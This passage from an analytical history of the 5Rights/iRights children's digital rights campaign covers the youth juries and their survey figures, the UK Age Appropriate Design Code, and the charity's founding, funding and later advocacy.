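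The right raises fewer free-speech problems than it might have, because the coalition had largely confined it to a child's own words. A commenter at The Scholarly Kitchen who had worked as a journalist worried about people removing stories they disliked, but the framework would not have given them that power. Padraig Reidy (2013) discussed the Californian law in *Social media erase button not a solution*, written for the free-expression group Index on Censorship. Even he agreed that people should be able to delete what they post about themselves, but he doubted that it would help much, since tagged photographs and mentions by others would remain. He also thought adults should judge the young less harshly. ISPreview raised a smaller problem that the coalition did not address. If the person who started a discussion deletes the opening post, pages of other people's replies may stop making sense.

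ISPreview also objected that websites have no foolproof way of telling who is under 18. Kidron answered that companies already offered anonymous checks, so a site could know "that a kid is a kid without knowing who they are". Afia relied more on trust and spoke of websites taking a leap of faith that children were being honest. For deletion, it is easier to give the button to everyone. Buckingham asked why only children should have such a right, though he wondered whether people would want to extend it to politicians. But giving everyone the same service does not work for the rule that companies should ask for data only from children who understand the request, because a company must know something about the child to follow it.

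The rights can also conflict, and Livingstone asked who would decide when safety and agency clashed. CRIN saw no real opposition between protecting children and giving them access. It argued that restrictions usually go too far and block suitable information about sex, drugs and politics, and that teaching children digital skills is generally the better safeguard. This is a good argument against crude filters, but it is less helpful in a case Buckingham described, in which distressed young people share their experiences of self-harm online. Removing the posts might protect some readers but cut off others who feel less alone for having found them. The coalition advised varying support by age and maturity, which is sensible for a parent who knows the child but hard for a website with millions of users.

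Livingstone's doubt about whether a voluntary movement could secure compliance carries some weight because she was advising the campaign at the time. Kidron told the Broadband Commission that the framework moved responsibility from children to service providers. She said that signatories were giving their games bedtimes, putting privacy settings next to the comment box and rewriting their terms so that a 12-year-old could understand them. These are useful changes, but she did not name the companies, so nobody could check her claim. Buckingham thought that frameworks of this kind still left individuals to do most of the work of claiming their rights. He was partly right, since a child still has to realise that she needs the delete button a company must provide.

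Mozilla and the children's games company Mind Candy backed iRights in 2015. Facebook and Twitter, which The Huffington Post UK called the most popular social networks, had not signed. Afia hoped the companies that had signed would put commercial pressure on the rest. Ian Walden, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, was less hopeful and said companies often needed prompting before they took privacy seriously. By June 2018 Afia had reached a similar view, telling the Lords committee that self-regulation had not worked at all for children and that companies had sacrificed children's interests for commercial gain.

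## From campaign to charity: youth juries, a new law and registration in 2018

### The youth juries

In 2015 the coalition commissioned researchers to find out what digital rights teenagers wanted. *Dramatizing Deliberation*, an article by the people who devised the method, describes nine youth juries of twelve people aged 12 to 17, held in London, Leeds and Nottingham. Organisers told the jurors they were putting the internet on trial. Each three-hour session had five parts, and each part opened with a short scene performed by student actors. In the first scene, the Internet appeared as a troubled woman complaining to her therapist that everybody misunderstood her. In another, she took a girl shopping, and every shopkeeper already knew the girl's address, her card details and what she had been looking at elsewhere.

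After each scene, the jurors told stories from their own lives, agreed on what the problem was and suggested solutions. They then split into small groups to turn the best ideas into recommendations, which they wrote on a poster. They did not vote, because the researchers wanted a broad list. The recommendations therefore show which ideas the jurors kept after debating them, but not how many jurors supported each one.

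The scene about deletion was a game show called "Delete or Disgrace". Its three contestants each pleaded to remove something they had put online when younger: an embarrassing film, some thoughtless comments about foreigners, and unkind remarks about a friend. All nine juries responded with stories of their own. One juror had a friend whose private conversation ended up on Facebook after the other person took a screenshot. Other pupils bullied the friend so badly that she changed schools.

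Most juries then split. Some jurors thought that people should take responsibility for whatever they posted, and one advised against putting anything online that you would not want written on the front of your house. Allsop and the *Independent* had made the same objection in 2015, but these jurors were among the people the right was meant to help. Others answered that people change, and that an employer should not judge them by what they were like at 13.

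The discussion moved on when nearly all the juries came to see that deleting a post does little good once other people have copied it, for example by taking a screenshot. Jurors suggested that apps should tell users when someone takes a screenshot of their photo, or that people should need consent before posting anything that involves someone else. The most ambitious idea was to link every copy of a photograph to the original, so that deleting one would delete them all. The juror who explained it recognised that this meant tracking, which the group had disliked when websites did it. Linking the copies would also remove a friend's copy automatically, a power that the framework had excluded to protect free speech.

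The jurors had found a weakness in the framework, because they worried less about their own posts than about what others did with them.

Stephen Coleman, Kruakae Pothong, Elvira Perez Vallejos and Ansgar Koene reported the full findings in a 5Rights publication in January 2017. By then the researchers had begun using filmed scenes in the juries because live actors were expensive. In *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries*, Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2019) compared 107 people who saw the live version with 109 who saw the same scenes on video, in seven further juries. Participants filled in a questionnaire before and after.

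On most questions the two groups gave similar answers:

| After the session | Live | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| It should be easier to remove embarrassing content about oneself | 84% | 83% |
| There should be a trustworthy place to go when upset by something online | 93% | 90% |
| Changed their minds about how digital technologies should work | 50% | 41% |
| Confident of influencing how digital technologies work for young people | 53% | 33% |
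| Feel in charge of what happens to them when using digital technologies | 53% | 36% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Dowthwaite and colleagues concluded that the format made no major difference and that teachers could use the cheaper videos, which they put online with instructions. This is reasonable for starting a discussion, but those two differences concern whether young people feel they have any power, which was much of the point of the juries. It is unclear from the study whether the format caused them, because the filmed juries also all took place in Nottingham, at least a third of them in schools, and had a less experienced facilitator.

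### What the juries can show

The framework was written before the juries met, so they cannot have shaped its original wording. The campaign also influenced the questions by identifying certain challenges it wanted the scenes to raise. Each scene corresponded to one of the five rights, and the questionnaire also followed the framework. So if jurors talked about deletion, data and digital skills, that is weak evidence that teenagers would have chosen those subjects themselves. They might have preferred to discuss the cost of phones, or their parents.

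The juries are better evidence of how teenagers think about a subject once someone has raised it. The researchers designed the scenes to leave the answer open. The argument over screenshots suggests that they succeeded, since the jurors ended up with views that differed from the campaign's original position.

The claims about changed attitudes need more caution. Before the live sessions, 60 per cent of jurors thought they should have more say in the digital world. Afterwards, 73 per cent agreed that people aged 12 to 18 should have a bigger say, which Dowthwaite and colleagues treat as an increase. But the first question was about the juror and the second about a whole age group, and the answers used different scales. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody checked later whether the new confidence had lasted.

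The published figures also differ. For what appear to be the same nine juries, *Dramatizing Deliberation* reports support for a bigger say at 83 per cent instead of 73, and the wish to be more in charge at 84 per cent instead of 90. It also says the sessions lasted three hours, while the later study says about two. These differences don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage. Koene, who worked on both the 2017 report and the 2019 study, had by then been a trustee of the 5Rights Foundation for about a year.

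Two other initiatives announced in 2015, both only advisory, reported at around the same time. Anne Longfield's Growing Up Digital taskforce recommended compulsory lessons in digital citizenship for children aged 4 to 14. It also wanted an ombudsman to settle disputes between children and social media companies, which would have answered a question the coalition had left open, but the government did not create one. Jenny Afia rewrote Instagram's terms and conditions for the taskforce in language a child could follow, to show that it was possible. In Scotland, the youth organisation Young Scot ran a commission of young people, whose report *Our Digital Rights* (2017) set out how the country could put the five rights into practice.

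### Kidron's amendment and the design code

The Data Protection Bill, which the Lords debated in the autumn of 2017, gave Kidron a chance to make some of this compulsory. The bill, which accompanied the GDPR, allowed children aged 13 and over to consent to online services using their data. Kidron worried that companies would then treat everyone between 13 and 17 as an adult. She proposed an amendment on the design of services, and peers from several parties supported it. After a first debate in November, the government backed a revised version, which the Lords accepted in December.

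The amendment became section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It requires the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, to write a code on age-appropriate design for online services that are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The Commissioner had to consult children, parents and experts in child development, and to take account of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the different needs of children at different ages. Because Kidron's wording includes "likely", a site popular with 14-year-olds is covered even if its terms say it is for adults, whereas California's deletion law gives a general website a reason not to find out whether minors use it.

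The ICO consulted on a draft of the Age Appropriate Design Code in 2019. News publishers complained that they might have to check readers' ages, and the ICO offered them reassurances. According to 5Rights' *Report and Financial Statements* for the year to March 2020, the new charity contributed research, children's views and technical solutions to the thinking behind the code. The ICO published the final version in January 2020. It came into force that September, and companies had a year to comply with its 15 standards.

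The right to know gained the most. When services ask for a child's data, they must explain what they do with it in language suited to the child's age. They must also collect no more than they need, keep privacy settings high by default, and not share a child's data without a compelling reason. The limit on sharing goes further than the framework did.

The campaign was less successful on the right to remove. Services must give children prominent, easy tools for using their data protection rights, which come close to the delete button Afia had wanted. But the GDPR gives children only a qualified right to erasure, and the coalition had wanted an unqualified one.

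The code is only a partial success for Kidron on reward technology. Under the code, companies should not nudge children into giving up data or weakening their privacy settings. It also discourages using children's data to keep them playing, for example by offering personalised advantages in a game for longer sessions. But because it is a data protection code, it has little effect on designs that work without personal data. It would largely not cover a game that gives random prizes to every player alike, even though such a game could be just as hard to stop playing.

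The code mostly leaves out the other two rights. It requires services to enforce their own published rules and restricts profiling that could feed children harmful material, but it does not set up the help for upset children called for in the framework. Parliament dealt with harmful content separately in the Online Safety Act 2023. A code for online services could do little about digital literacy, which depends on schools.

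The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, but breaking the code does not in itself make a company liable. The maximum fine for breaking data protection law is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is still far more than iRights signatories faced.

In the summer of 2021, shortly before the one-year grace period ended, several large companies changed their services for teenagers. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening, and Instagram began making new accounts for younger teenagers private. The timing suggests that the code influenced these changes, but the companies were also under pressure in the United States, and they made many of the changes in countries where the code does not apply.

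The code is still in force in 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened its legal basis by adding a requirement to data protection law that providers consider how best to protect and support children when designing services children are likely to use. The ICO put the code under review after that Act. It had opened investigations in March 2025 into how TikTok, Reddit and Imgur handled children's data.

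### A charity with accounts and trustees

The Data Protection Act became law on 23 May 2018, eight days before the 5Rights Foundation became a charity. Kidron, as a legislator, and the coalition around her therefore secured the amendment. The foundation contributed later, when the ICO was deciding what the code would contain.

The foundation was formed as a company on 22 March 2018, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION (11271356)*. The Charity Commission's *Governance 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION* records its registration as a charity (number 1178581) on 31 May. Kidron and Peter Wanless, then chief executive of the NSPCC, became trustees on the day the company was formed. Koene and Amani Abou-Zeid, an African Union commissioner, joined in June, and the Romanian politician Manuel Costescu in October. The trustees' appointment dates come from a later register entry,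 the Charity Commission's *5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, which omits trustees who had already stepped down. By March 2020 the board also included the barrister Helena Kennedy and Louise Macdonald, the head of Young Scot.

The charity's four stated objects are to relieve the needs of children in relation to their digital activities, to develop the skills they need in a society where services are mainly digital, to protect their physical and mental health, and to advance education in digital literacy, including through research. The trustees last amended the governing document in August 2021, so the 2018 wording may have been different.

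Surprisingly, these objects do not mention rights, although English law recognises the promotion of human rights as a charitable purpose. They do not mention changing the law either. A charity in England and Wales may campaign for new laws to further its purposes, but it cannot have a change in the law as its purpose. In the accounts, the trustees describe their approach as advocating for fair legislation, regulation, standards and technical controls. Education and skills, which the design code could do least about, are prominent in the objects, but most of the activity reported for 2019/20 concerns policy and design.

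The earliest award in 360Giving's *5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, a summary of grants that funders have chosen to publish, dates from 10 September 2018. Find that Charity lists it as £175,000 from the Paul Hamlyn Foundation to help establish the organisation between then and January 2020. The charity received £464,071 in grants and £45,947 in donations from March 2018 to March 2019, so at least £289,000 of the grant money came from other sources. The accounts do not name the funders.

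The organisation was still very small. It spent £238,090 in that first period, including £16,000 on setting itself up, and employed an average of 1.4 people. Kidron's company, Cross Street Films, paid £33,567 of the charity's costs and was reimbursed. The charity worked rent-free from a trustee's premises. A year later its income had more than doubled to £1.1 million and its average number of staff had risen to 5.3.

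With money and staff, the foundation could take on work that a coalition of volunteers and signatories would have struggled to do. It helped the United Nations committee that oversees the Convention to draft a General Comment, an official interpretation of the treaty, on the digital environment. For this, it ran 26 workshops with 700 children on six continents. The committee adopted the General Comment in 2021. It is more modest than the new protocol Kidron had asked for, because it explains states' existing duties and creates no new ones, but it did settle that the 1989 treaty applies to the internet.

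The foundation also helped Rwanda's government with a child online protection policy. In 2019/20, £679,063 of the charity's income was restricted to purposes that funders had agreed in advance, including £482,991 for child online protection. A charity has to spend such grants on their agreed purposes, whereas a coalition could drop a subject when its members lost interest.

Outsiders can also check more than they could in the iRights years. The charity publishes audited accounts, and trustees must declare their dealings with it, which is how the payments by Kidron's company became public. In *Transparency*, 5Rights lists its recent funders and extends its refusal of technology companies' money to their philanthropic arms. The list includes Omidyar, a name associated with the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The rule does not exclude fortunes made in technology, because a founder's private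 giving is separate from the company's. The foundation does not publish how much each funder gave.

A sceptic might also point to Elizabeth Denham, who was responsible for the design code as Information Commissioner and became a trustee in January 2022, soon after leaving office. She brought detailed knowledge of how the code works, but her presence makes the foundation a less independent judge of the code's success.

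### The five rights today

The foundation has since changed what its name stands for. Its website now lists the five rights as privacy, safety, development, agency and participation, and presents the original framework as the manifesto of the early campaign. Privacy covers much of the old rights to remove and to know. Safety remains, and agency replaces conscious use. Digital literacy has no direct successor, though it fits within development, and participation is a new heading.

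The new list is closer to the Convention, so it is easier to use in arguments before a government or a court, but it is less useful to a teenager with a problem. From the right to remove, she could tell that a website should let her delete her photograph, but she would have to interpret a right to privacy to reach such a definite conclusion. This matters less than it would have in 2015, because the design code and other laws now specify some of what the rights mean in practice.

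Wanless succeeded Kidron as chair in June 2025, and Kidron became honorary president (5Rights, 2025). The charity had an income of £1.81 million and spent £1.65 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION*, and the charity reports spending £1.69 million the year after. In September 2026 it organised a letter from 144 organisations and experts to the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories wanted companies to prove, with independent audits, that their services were safe before offering them to children, and opposed relying mainly on bans, according to 5Rights' *Regulate tech, not kids, say 140+ organisations and experts* (2026). The foundation still supports some age limits. In 5Rights' *Access limitations must be part of age-appropriate design*, its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach,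 calls for strict enforcement of laws that keep under-13s off personalised services, including social media, games and AI chatbots.
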